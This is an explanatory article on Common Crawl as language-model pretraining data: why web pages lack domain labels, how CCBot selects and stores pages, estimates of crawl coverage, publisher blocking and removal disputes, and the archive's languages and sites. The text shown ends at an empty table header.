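# Web-crawled training text without domain labels: what Common Crawl contains and why it is hard to curate

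## What a web corpus is and why it has no domain labels

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short word or part of a word. It acquires most of this ability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it is adjusted to better predict each token in a very large body of text, called a corpus. A web corpus consists of pages copied from the internet by a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds. The main public supplier is Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit whose archive goes back to 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla, examined 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl.

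Developers measure corpora in tokens, and the count depends a little on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens in the training mix for the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports 6.35 trillion for nearly the same text with a different tokenizer.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers have held back from training. For each token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the held-out text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, in this case 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, preferred bits per byte, which spreads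 the loss over bytes of text so that one can compare models with different tokenizers:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

Their corpus had about 0.293 tokens per byte, so the model in the example would score about 0.59. Developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Benchmark scores mean less if the questions are posted on the web and end up in the training text. Researchers call this problem benchmark contamination.

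Pretraining needs no human annotation, because the correct prediction is the token that comes next in the text. Models can therefore train on raw web pages, and Baack points out that training sets of this size are too big for people to label or review by hand. But the lack of labels makes curation harder, because people must decide which text to keep, drop or repeat without knowing what the corpus contains.

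### Two meanings of "domain"

In work on language models, a domain is a part of a corpus that shares a subject or a kind of writing, such as medicine or court opinions. A domain label is a tag on a document that gives its domain. "Domain" also means the registered name of a website, such as example.org. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) calls a site's name its "URL domain" (a URL is a web address) and uses "domain" alone only for a part of a corpus. It also separates a document's subject, which it calls topic, from its kind of writing, which it calls format. For example, a page about asthma can be a research article, a forum thread or an advert for inhalers.

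The two meanings of "domain" are easy to confuse because a few sites are nearly domains in both senses. The preprint server arXiv, for example, holds almost only research papers, mostly in mathematics, physics and computer science. Early corpora relied on such sites and collections.

### When the source served as the label

People assembled the early corpora from collections they had picked, so anyone training on them knew what kind of text they contained. BookCorpus, which OpenAI used for its first GPT model, held more than 11,000 books, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). OpenAI's WebText consisted of pages linked in Reddit posts that earned at least 3 karma, the site's score for votes. Being liked by Reddit users is a looser kind of label because it doesn't identify a page's subject. An extended version of WebText, WebText2, had 20.3 million documents, according to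 *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on five sources, listed with their sizes in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Filtered Common Crawl made up 410 billion of the roughly 499 billion tokens available, or 82%, but supplied only 60% of the training text. WebText2 supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. Over 300 billion tokens of training, Wikipedia was repeated 3.4 times, while less than half of the Common Crawl text was used. The researchers accepted a little overfitting (learning particular passages too closely) in return for training more on text they thought was good. Giving a domain a larger share of training than it has in the corpus is called upsampling, and they could do it because they knew which source each document came from.

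DeepMind's researchers chose the proportions for their model Gopher more systematically. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021) they fixed Wikipedia at 2% and code at 3%, tried seven ways of dividing the rest among their other sources, and compared the resulting losses. They kept the split that gave 50% of the rest to their own web collection, 30% to books, 10% to news and 10% to C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl.

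The Pile took source labelling furthest. Gao and colleagues at the volunteer research group EleutherAI observed that most large models used Common Crawl "for most or all of their data", and built an 825-gibibyte alternative out of 22 named parts. Filtered Common Crawl text has a weight of 18%, the biomedical archive PubMed Central 14%, arXiv 9%, American court opinions 6%, and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron 0.14%.

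Even here, some labels are less informative about subject than others. A developer can infer the subject from "PubMed Central", but "OpenSubtitles" indicates only film and television dialogue, which can be about anything. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, covers subjects from programming to gardening to Buddhism. The largest of the 22 parts comes from Common Crawl, and its label indicates little more than that the text came from web pages.

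### How one crawl came to supply most of the text

Demand for training tokens grew faster than named collections did. One weighted pass through the Pile, including repeats, is roughly 395 billion tokens, while the company Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion, about sixty times as many. Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training text and, five years later, 0.04% of Olmo 3's, although the two Wikipedia datasets had about the same number of tokens.

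| Corpus | Tokens in the training mix | Share from general web crawls | Share from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 60%, plus 22% from pages linked on Reddit | 3% |
| The Pile (2021) | about 395 billion | 18%, plus 10% from pages linked on Reddit | 1.5% |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 76% | 0.04% |
| Beam (2026) | 23.8 trillion | 40% | no separate figure |

Researchers argued for using web data alone on grounds of quality as well as quantity. RefinedWeb, the 2023 corpus behind the Falcon models, contained about 5 trillion tokens, all from Common Crawl, and its paper is subtitled "Outperforming curated corpora with web data only". FineWeb and DCLM followed in 2024, each with trillions of tokens from Common Crawl alone. Wettig and colleagues complain that such corpora come with no summary of their contents. They add that once corpora were no longer divided into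 named parts, researchers turned from balancing domains to cleaning pages and scoring their quality.

Olmo 3's mix is typical of the open models. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. Another 2.6% is mathematical web pages, which also come from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl's total share is about 79%.

The newest models get a substantial share of their training text from sources other than Common Crawl. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's mix is 40% general web pages, 35% code, and 24% science, technology and mathematics. To build it, Reflection started from 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. Some of the code and science text also comes from web pages, and Reflection could count it separately only because it had first sorted its pages by subject.

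Researchers still often treat a text's source as its domain. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven training domains for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and one of them covers all general web pages, whatever their subject. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026), a study of how to set data proportions during training, uses five domains: mathematical code and proofs, arXiv, Reddit, Stack Exchange and all of C4. Tuning the share of C4 can help a developer decide whether to use more web text, but not which web text to use.

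### Why the labels are missing

A crawler finds web addresses by following links, and Common Crawl ranks sites by how well other sites link to them, regardless of subject. Wettig and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, whose makers started from a hierarchy of concepts and looked for pictures of each. Common Crawl also leaves classification to its users as a matter of policy. Its director told Baack that it is "up to the downstream user to do content classification", because a page that one user would discard may be one that another needs. For example, someone measuring how common hate speech is in a country wants the hate speech left in.

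A site's name is a poor substitute for a domain label. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 URL domains with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. One person could sort the larger ones by hand in a few months, but there are too many smaller ones to sort this way. A single label also doesn't fit a site such as Stack Exchange, which covers many subjects, or a university's site, which may hold lecture notes, match reports and canteen menus.

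Authors can label their own pages with a description and a list of keywords in the header of the HTML, the code in which pages are written. But they don't have to fill these in or be honest, and spammers have good reason to lie. Even the file type that a web server declares can be wrong, so Common Crawl runs a detector, Apache Tika, over the entire crawl and records the detected type next to the declared one.

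Any subject information the author supplied mostly disappears when developers reduce the page to text. In the August 2018 release, the compressed plain-text files came to 6.9 tebibytes, compared with 67.8 for the raw pages. Most of the difference is page code that developers wouldn't want a model to learn, but the author's keywords and description are removed too. Better extraction tools also remove menus, and a menu trail such as "Vegetables, Tomatoes, Diseases" is often the closest thing a page has to a subject label.

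Without labels, the remaining way to learn a document's domain is to read it. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. One person reading nonstop at one second per document would need about 8,000 years to get through them.

### What a stored page carries

Suppose that a gardening club runs a site at example.org, and that one of its pages gives advice on late blight, a disease of tomatoes, with a dozen comments from members underneath. After a crawl, the record of that page in Common Crawl's index might look like this:

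| Field | Value for the invented page |
|---|---|
| Address | registered name example.org, path ending in "blight-again" |
| Time of the visit | 14 June 2025, 09:12:40 UTC |
| Server's response | 200, meaning success |
| File type, declared and detected | HTML, HTML |
| Character encoding | UTF-8 |
| Languages, as guessed by software | English, Latin |
| Content digest | a short code computed from the page, identical for identical copies |
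| Cut off before the end? | no |
| Place in the archive | file name, position and length |

Common Crawl's *URL Index* lists 30 columns, 17 of which hold the address or part of it. No column gives the subject or the kind of writing. A developer who has only the record cannot tell that the page is advice on plant disease followed by comments, who wrote it, whether the advice is sound, or whether the club copied it from a seed merchant. The word "blight" in the address is a hint, but many sites number their pages instead. The recorded time is when the crawler fetched the page, which may be years after someone wrote the text.

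The language field comes from an automatic detector that Common Crawl has run on each HTML page since August 2018. The detector guesses up to three languages per page (*August Crawl Archive Introduces Language Annotations*, 2018). Latin plant names could plausibly explain the second entry in the table.

Common Crawl's *Get Started* describes a separate set of metadata files that keep each page's title, header tags and links, while the plain-text files record little about a page beyond its address, date and guessed language. Titles help somewhat, but they can be ambiguous. The guide's example is titled "Saturn - Wikipedia", and a program would still have to work out that the page is about the planet, not the god or the make of car. The recorded titles are also not always reliable. Common Crawl's list of known errors includes one that made the metadata files record the last title element on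 a page instead of the first.

### What labels would allow

With labels, a developer can set the proportions of different domains within web text, as OpenAI did for its five sources. Olmo 3's developers used a classifier to sort their web pages into 24 topics, then chose how much of each to use. The choice matters because different tests benefit from different text. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best proportions, the search gave more weight to science and technology for MMLU, and to hobbies, fashion and tutorials for HellaSwag.

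Labels also let developers see how much a filter removes from each subject, not just the total. Reflection ran a standard set of filters over the web pages on mathematics, code and science that it had chosen to keep for Beam, and found that they would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this kind of loss to a rule that drops pages with too few letters, which removes pages full of formulas along with garbled text.

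Finding a model's gaps is another use. Raw loss is a bad guide to them, since some text is harder to predict for any model. Gao and colleagues got round this by taking GPT-3's loss on each part of the Pile, subtracting its loss on ordinary web pages, and then subtracting the same difference for a smaller model trained on the Pile itself:

Δ = (GPT-3 loss on the part − GPT-3 loss on web pages) − (Pile model's loss on the part − Pile model's loss on web pages)

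A high Δ means GPT-3 does worse on that part than the difficulty of the text would explain, so more text of that kind would probably help. Calculating Δ requires text that someone has already separated by domain.

Without labels, developers remove unwanted material more crudely, using lists of sites known for spam or pornography. Li and colleagues and Olmo 3's developers both do this at the start of their pipelines. Such lists miss unwanted pages on otherwise ordinary sites. If each document had a label, developers could remove only those pages.

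Developers also use domain labels simply to document a corpus. For *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), a language model for Polish, the developers trained a classifier on about 15 gigabytes of text from sources with a clear subject and used it to describe their corpus. The Common Crawl portion had a larger share of news and technology, while the hand-picked portion had more law, science and humanities. The classifier was right 78% of the time on held-out examples, so more than one label in five was probably wrong. Many of the errors were likely to be between neighbouring subjects, so the developers merged the labels into eight broad categories, and they called the resulting shares approximate.

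## How Common Crawl chooses and stores pages

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. The newest, for November 2026, holds 2.20 billion pages that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, fetched between 6 and 19 November. The rules for choosing those pages matter to anyone who trains a model on them, because later filtering cannot recover a page that CCBot never fetched.

### Choosing the addresses

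CCBot works from CrawlDB, a database that held 25 billion known addresses in August 2023. A snapshot of two billion pages would be less than a tenth of that. According to Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, staff add addresses each month from the main crawl, from smaller crawls that only look for new pages, and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that some sites publish for crawlers. CrawlDB also records when CCBot last tried each address and a score for how well other sites link to it.

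The score is the site's harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach the site by following links from all the others. For a site x,

H(x) = the sum, over every other site y, of 1 ÷ d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

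Suppose the whole web is five sites. A blog links to the gardening club at example.org, the club links to a seed merchant, the merchant links to a newspaper, and the newspaper and a university link to each other.

| Site | Direct links from | Sum | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | merchant, university | 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 | 2.83 |
| University | newspaper | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 | 2.08 |
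| Seed merchant | club | 1 + 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Gardening club | blog | 1 | 1.00 |
| Blog | none | 0 | 0 |

The university and the club each have one incoming link, but the university's score is twice as high because its link comes from a site that all the others lead to.

Common Crawl has relied on harmonic centrality since 2017, when Nagel (2017) released a map of links between 385 million hosts in *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph*. A host is the full name of a server, such as forum.example.org, and one URL domain can have several. PageRank, devised by Google's founders, gives a link more weight if it comes from an important site, while harmonic centrality counts all sites equally. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality is better at avoiding spam. Some spam still gets through, and staff step in by hand when CCBot gets stuck in a network of junk pages that link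 to each other.

A URL domain's score determines how many of its pages CCBot may fetch. Within that limit, CCBot ranks pages partly by how many links point to them, with some randomness so that low-ranked pages sometimes get in. It prioritizes pages it has never fetched or has not fetched for a while. A snapshot therefore contains only some Wikipedia articles.

CCBot also tracks how often pages change and visits unchanged pages less and less often (Common Crawl, 2026). If the gardening club's page on tomato blight hasn't changed for years, it may be missing from the newest snapshot but present in an older one.

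Common Crawl has no fixed minimum score. The cut-off depends on a monthly quota, which the director told Baack in 2023 was about three billion pages. The director expected a crawl ten times that size to contain more junk because it would include more low-ranked pages.

### Fetching and storing

Before taking anything from a site, CCBot reads the site's robots.txt, a file where the owner states which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore this file, but Common Crawl obeys it. CCBot then works through its list in 100 batches over about two weeks, saving mostly HTML and few images or PDFs. It stops reading any file at 5 mebibytes. Until March 2025 the limit was 1 mebibyte, so some long documents in older snapshots are cut off partway.

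Common Crawl stores the result in three forms, each split into 100,000 files. The sizes below are for November 2026, in tebibytes (1 TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes).

| File type | Contents | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | the server's full response, including the page's HTML | 87.78 TiB |
| WAT | metadata, such as headers, titles and links | 14.26 TiB |
| WET | plain text without the HTML | 6.03 TiB |

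The text takes up about 3 kilobytes per page after compression. Many developers skip the WET files and extract text from the WARC files with their own tools. CCBot shuffles pages before writing them, so each WARC file is roughly a random sample of about 22,000 pages. Researchers can therefore study a snapshot by downloading a few hundred files.

The table compares the size of Common Crawl's newest snapshot, reported in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026), with the figures in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) and *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025).

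| Snapshot | Pages | Uncompressed size | Hosts | URL domains | New addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 378 TiB | 45.2 million | 36.8 million | 636 million |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 354.59 TiB | 40.8 million | 33.6 million | 479 million |
| November 2026 | 2.20 billion | 382.14 TiB | 41.2 million | 34.2 million | 767.9 million |

New addresses, meaning those that no earlier crawl had visited, made up between 23% and 35% of these snapshots, so most of each one consists of return visits. Common Crawl advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month on its home page, but no snapshot since August 2025 has had more than 2.61 billion pages in total. The whole archive has passed 300 billion pages, which must include many repeats.

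### How much a crawl covers

Nobody knows how many pages the web has, so Common Crawl can't calculate its coverage by dividing its page count by the total. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) estimate coverage from the overlap between crawls. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the fish they catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

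Their model is an urn containing N addresses. Between one crawl and the next, a share α of the addresses survives, and new addresses replace the rest. Each crawl then draws M addresses at random, so its coverage is c = M/N. An address from the first crawl is still in the urn after a time Δt with probability α^Δt, and if it is, the later crawl draws it with probability c. The expected share of the first crawl that reappears in the later one is therefore

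g(Δt) = c · α^Δt

Taking logarithms gives log g = log c + Δt · log α, a straight line in Δt. Its slope gives the survival rate α, and its intercept gives the coverage c.

They tested this on the German Academic Web, an archive of 15 crawls of German university sites between 2013 and 2021. The points fell close to a line, with c = 0.46 and α = 0.73 per year. Each crawl captured a little under half of the pages within its reach, and half of all addresses disappeared within about 2.2 years. By the formula, a crawl would share about 34% of its addresses with one made a year later and 10% with one made five years later.

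The simple formula does not fit Common Crawl. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), three of the Foundation's engineers, tested it in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* on 51 snapshots from 2020 to 2025, counting URL domains instead of single pages. They estimated c and α from the overlap between pairs of snapshots, and again from the running total of different URL domains over a series of snapshots. The two estimates would agree if the urn were a good description, but the overlaps gave a higher survival rate because long-lived sites dominate them, while newcomers dominate the running total.

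The engineers then split the urn into a core, whose URL domains never disappear and appear in every crawl, and a shell of shorter-lived ones. If κ is the core's share of the urn, the overlap becomes

g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ) · c · α^Δt

where c and α now describe only the shell. Both methods gave a κ of about 0.4 for Common Crawl, with c at about 0.78. For the German archive, κ was 0.06, α was 0.62 and c was 0.51. Part of the gap in κ probably comes from the unit of counting, since a university's site can last for decades while its pages come and go.

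A coverage of 0.78 refers to the URL domains that the crawler's own rules make eligible, not to the whole web, and CCBot may take only a few pages from each. The engineer Baack interviewed called the archive's share of all addresses "very, very small". The two methods still give somewhat different estimates of the shell's coverage, which suggests that CCBot is more likely to catch some short-lived sites than others.

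The split matters most to developers who pool snapshots from several years. Suppose that, of 100 eligible URL domains, 40 are in the core and 60 in the shell, and that nine in ten shell domains survive from one crawl to the next (an illustrative figure). Each snapshot would then capture the 40 core sites and about 47 others. After twelve snapshots, the pool would contain about 160 different sites. The core would make up a quarter of the sites but 46% of the captures, because each core site would appear twelve times and the average shell site between four and five times. The core's share of the final corpus would then depend on how the developer removes duplicates. Using only the newest snapshot avoids the repetition but loses sites that have since vanished.

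### Sites with few links and languages other than English

The link map for September to November 2025 contained 100.7 million URL domains, and the November 2025 snapshot had pages from 36.8 million. Some of the others were dead or returned only errors, but many were too poorly linked to be included. Baack worries that this disadvantages communities with little online presence, whose sites attract few links from other sites.

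English pages made up about 41% of a snapshot from spring 2026, according to Momentic's *Common Crawl publishes an AI Visibility Audit guide* (2026). One reason is that CCBot runs on servers in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to send American visitors the English version. The archive can therefore include a site but lack its pages in the language most of its readers use.

### Publishers that block the crawler

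Large social networks such as Facebook have blocked CCBot for years. News publishers began blocking it when they realised that AI companies were training on their articles, and Baack listed the New York Times among them in 2024. By 2026 Press Gazette counted CCBot among the AI crawlers that news sites block most. The July 2026 snapshot has three records from bbc.com, according to Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*. Common Crawl warns in its guide for site owners that some may be blocking CCBot without knowing it, because network and firewall services now block AI crawlers by default.

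The Foundation's release figures give a rough measure of the trend. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the number of hosts with at least one captured page fell by 9% and URL domains by 7%, while pages fell by only 4%. More blocking would produce this pattern, but so would a change in how CCBot distributes its crawl budget.

When a site blocks CCBot, the sites it links to can also get lower scores, even if they allow the crawler. The link map includes hosts that CCBot has never visited, as long as a crawled page links to them. In the five-site example, a newspaper that blocked CCBot would therefore keep its score of 2.83, because the merchant and the university still link to it. But CCBot could no longer see the newspaper's links, so the university's score would drop from 2.08 to zero. On the real web, most well-known sites have many incoming links, so losing one would rarely matter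 this much.

### Removal requests and the paywall dispute

When a publisher blocks CCBot, the articles it has already collected stay in the older snapshots, so many publishers have also asked for those articles to be deleted. In September 2025 the Foundation began publishing an opt-out registry, a list of every legal request it had received, because many users of the data didn't know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry includes the BBC, the Guardian, Reuters and the Associated Press, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, covers more than 900 news sites. Developers who want to honour the requests have to remove those sites from their own copies.

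On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who accused the Common Crawl Foundation of misleading publishers about removals. The Foundation's public search tool reported "no captures" for over 1,000 URL domains, including nytimes.com, although the archive still held their articles. Most of these domains belonged to publishers that had requested removal, according to metehanai's summary in *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* (2025) reports that Reisner also found no sign that anyone had modified the archive's content files since 2016.

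The Foundation replied the same day. It denied lying to publishers and said it had made the requested changes "to the extent technically possible". It said that deleting anything quickly from an archive of many petabytes is difficult, and that nobody there had ever claimed the work was complete. It also denied that it had grown close to the AI industry, though it acknowledged that AI companies are among its recent donors.

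The Foundation answered that CCBot does not log in to sites or go behind paywalls. Even if that is true, the archive can contain subscriber-only articles, because some news sites send the full text to every visitor and rely on code in the browser to hide it from people who haven't paid. A crawler that saves the HTML without running that code gets the whole article.

In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the New York Times and Bloomberg, sent the Foundation a cease-and-desist letter. Search Engine Land reports that the group demanded the removal of its members' articles, including paywalled ones, and complained that the Foundation had told some publishers it was complying, then cited costs and delays. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance calls for the registry to carry a warning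 that unauthorised use of the listed sites breaches Common Crawl's terms. In its submission to a British government consultation on copyright, Common Crawl argued that opt-outs should bind whoever trains on the data, and that archives should be free to keep collecting.

### Attempts to crawl differently

The Foundation tries to fill gaps in language coverage by changing where the crawl starts. Volunteers can donate lists of sites in their language, and CCBot follows links outward from them. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes the preparation of one such list from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Ten native speakers each rated 3,000 URL domains, looking at 20 articles per domain, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same domains. GPT-4o accepted 95.7% of the sites that the speakers rated high quality and rejected 93.6% of those they wanted to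 discard. It was less consistent on sites between these extremes, rejecting a larger share of medium-quality sites (28.9%) than of low-quality ones (23.4%).

The Foundation dropped the sites that people had rated low or worse, those that the model rejected, and those without a description, many of which were probably offline. It looked for the remaining 19,001 in its three latest snapshots and found only 46% of them with a recorded language. It then removed 801 that no longer had any Arabic text, which left 18,200. The institute had compiled its list from older Common Crawl data, so the list contains only sites that CCBot had already visited, and CCBot had largely stopped returning to many of them. Any new Arabic sites will have to come from links on the listed ones. The Foundation has not yet reported how much Arabic text the list adds.

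In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) asks more broadly whether a site's links are a good guide to the value of its text. Ostendorff, who works for the Foundation, scored about 3 million pages from 532,628 hosts in an early 2024 snapshot using ten classifiers, small models that rate a page from its text. Six rate how useful the page is likely to be for training, and four rate how well it fits a topic such as medicine. About half of the variation in scores was between hosts, and the rest was between pages on the same host.

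Ostendorff then simulated crawls limited to 10% of the pages. Taking hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as taking them at random, depending on the classifier. An ideal crawler, given every host's quality in advance, would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. The centrality order reached only 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 for the random order. These results cast doubt on the director's expectation that lower-ranked sites would mostly add junk.

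In the simulations, a better policy fetched three pages from each host, scored them, and spent the rest of the budget on the hosts with the best samples. Per page fetched, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling every host to the same depth, though the advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew. The scores of the three pages predicted the quality of the rest of the host fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match.

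The real crawl did not favour high-quality hosts. Across 5.65 million hosts, the correlation between how fully CCBot had crawled a host and how many of its pages passed a quality filter was −0.08. Ostendorff estimates that CCBot left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched in that snapshot although it had their addresses, and that 62% of them were on 6.5% of hosts. This assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. Many of the unfetched pages belong to news publishers and scholarly repositories. News publishers tend to block crawlers, so CCBot might not be able to collect all of these pages.

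Ostendorff ran the simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and did not run a live crawl or train a model on the result. Some evidence on training comes from Craw4LLM, a 2025 system that scores every page it fetches to decide where to crawl next. Ostendorff reports that models trained on Craw4LLM's selection reached 95.3% of the performance of an ideal selection, compared with 78.1% for random crawling and 69.5% for following the most-linked pages.

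The main risk of using quality scores to steer a crawler is that the classifier's biases would carry over into the archive. The classifier behind the DCLM corpus gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while one from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus gave English hosts the higher median, 0.49 against 0.37. Crawlers guided by these two classifiers would collect very different samples of the web. Developers can later apply a different filter to archived pages, but pages the crawler skipped may no longer be online.

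## What the collected pages contain

About two-fifths of Common Crawl's captures yield too little text to be useful for training. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied the 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that 58% of the captures (112.7 billion of 194.9 billion) had at least 500 characters of main text, about one short paragraph. The rest include login screens, navigation pages and pages that their software could not read. Of the pages that met the threshold in August 2026, 54% had at least 300 words and 21% had fewer than 150.

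Figures for what Common Crawl contains depend on which pages researchers counted. Some studies sampled raw captures or pages with enough text, while others examined a corpus that developers had already cleaned.

### Languages

Visokay and colleagues used the languages that Common Crawl records for each page. In August 2026, 35.9% of the pages with enough text were in English only, 37.3% had no English, 25.0% had both English and another language, and 1.7% had no recorded language. These proportions have changed little since January 2019, when 39.0% were in English only. The gardening club's page would count as mixed because it includes Latin plant names.

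English therefore accounts for between 36% and 61% of these pages, depending on how the mixed ones are counted. The figure of about 41% for spring 2026 falls in between because each page is assigned to its main language. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower share, 28.1%, based on 1,904 raw captures from six 2026 snapshots. Most of the gap is probably because the paper included captures with little or no text and used a different language detector.

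Most other languages have far less text. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a study from Nvidia, lists the number of tokens obtained in each language from one autumn 2022 snapshot.

| Language | Tokens (billions) | English tokens for each token |
|---|---|---|
| English | 284.3 | 1 |
| Russian | 94.5 | 3 |
| German | 49.0 | 6 |
| Spanish | 46.5 | 6 |
| French | 44.3 | 6 |
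| Indonesian | 10.9 | 26 |
| Arabic | 5.7 | 50 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 109 |
| Bengali | 0.9 | 316 |
| Kannada | 0.18 | 1,579 |

Chinese and Japanese are missing because the researchers' extraction software could not handle languages written without spaces. They took those two from another corpus.

According to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, 122 languages each had less than 0.1% of pages in Common Crawl's official counts for August 2026. The title's speaker total is much less certain than the page shares, because Keenable found speaker estimates for only seven of the 122 languages.

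The official counts also omit many languages. The detector that Common Crawl uses can identify 160 languages, while *MADLAD-400*, a corpus drawn from every snapshot up to August 2022, covers 419. Pages in languages the detector cannot identify are presumably counted as unknown or as a related language.

### Sites

By Common Crawl's count, 55.4% of the web addresses in its March 2025 snapshot had generic endings such as .com and .org, 42.4% had country endings such as .de, and 1.9% had endings from the group that includes .edu and .gov.

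Visokay and colleagues sorted URL domains by PageRank. The table shows their estimates for August 2026, counting only pages with enough text.

| Position in the ranking | Share of URL domains | Share of pages | Typical sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 0.001% | 2.7% | WordPress.org, Vimeo, the Internet Archive, Harvard |
| Next three tiers | 1% | 26.7% | universities, national newspapers, government bodies, established companies |
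| Bottom two tiers | 99% | 70.5% | small businesses, local organisations, personal sites |

On average, a URL domain in the top 1% supplies about 40 times as many pages as one outside it, but there are so many small sites that they still supply most of the pages. Examples from the bottom tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

The same pattern remains after cleaning. Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 larger URL domains and 14.7 million smaller ones in a cleaned sample. The number of documents per site in that sample roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the tenth-largest site has about a tenth as many documents as the largest.

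*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides page counts by site for 96 Common Crawl snapshots, before any filtering. It also provides the addresses that remain in three filtered corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and the multilingual CulturaX, so readers can check which sites each set of filters kept.

The archive can change a lot in a short time. In Hagar's files (nhagar's *CC-domain-counts* on Hugging Face), the one for March 2017 has 52.9 million rows and the one for October 2017 has 80.2 million, an increase of half. The web did not grow that fast, so most of the increase must come from how Common Crawl chose its pages. Common Crawl adopted harmonic centrality that year, which may be part of the reason.

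*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) audits C4, a filtered corpus that Google researchers built from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. C4 had 365 million English documents and 156 billion tokens. Its largest source was Google's patent site, ahead of Wikipedia and the New York Times, and the audit also found a surprising amount of text from American military websites. About half of the pages sampled came from servers in the United States.

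### How old the pages are

Dodge and colleagues also estimated the age of C4's pages by checking when the Internet Archive first saved each page in a sample of one million. For 92% of the sample, that date was between 2011 and 2019. Some pages are older than this method suggests, because the Archive can save a page only after it is published.

Publication dates would be a more direct measure, but most pages don't have one that a program can read. Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) analysed 490,000 English pages sampled from Common Crawl. It found that only 10% to 15% of the pages in each sample had a publication date in their HTML, and that these were not a random subset.

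Pew's figures for AI writing do allow a rough estimate of how many pages are recent. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) gives the main result as about 10% of 10,000 pages sampled in July 2026. Among dated pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third. Suppose that nearly all AI-written pages are newer than ChatGPT and that the dated pages are typical. Then

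share of pages newer than ChatGPT ≈ 10% ÷ (more than 33%), or less than 30%

On these assumptions, at least 70% of the pages in a snapshot from the summer of 2026 would be more than three and a half years old. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because news sites and blogs are more likely than other sites to date their pages.

### Topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown of subjects and kinds of writing. They used rule-based filters and deduplication to reduce 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to 200 billion English tokens. Small classifiers trained to imitate a large language model then assigned each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The table gives each category's percentage of the cleaned sample.

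| Size of category | Topics | Formats |
|---|---|---|
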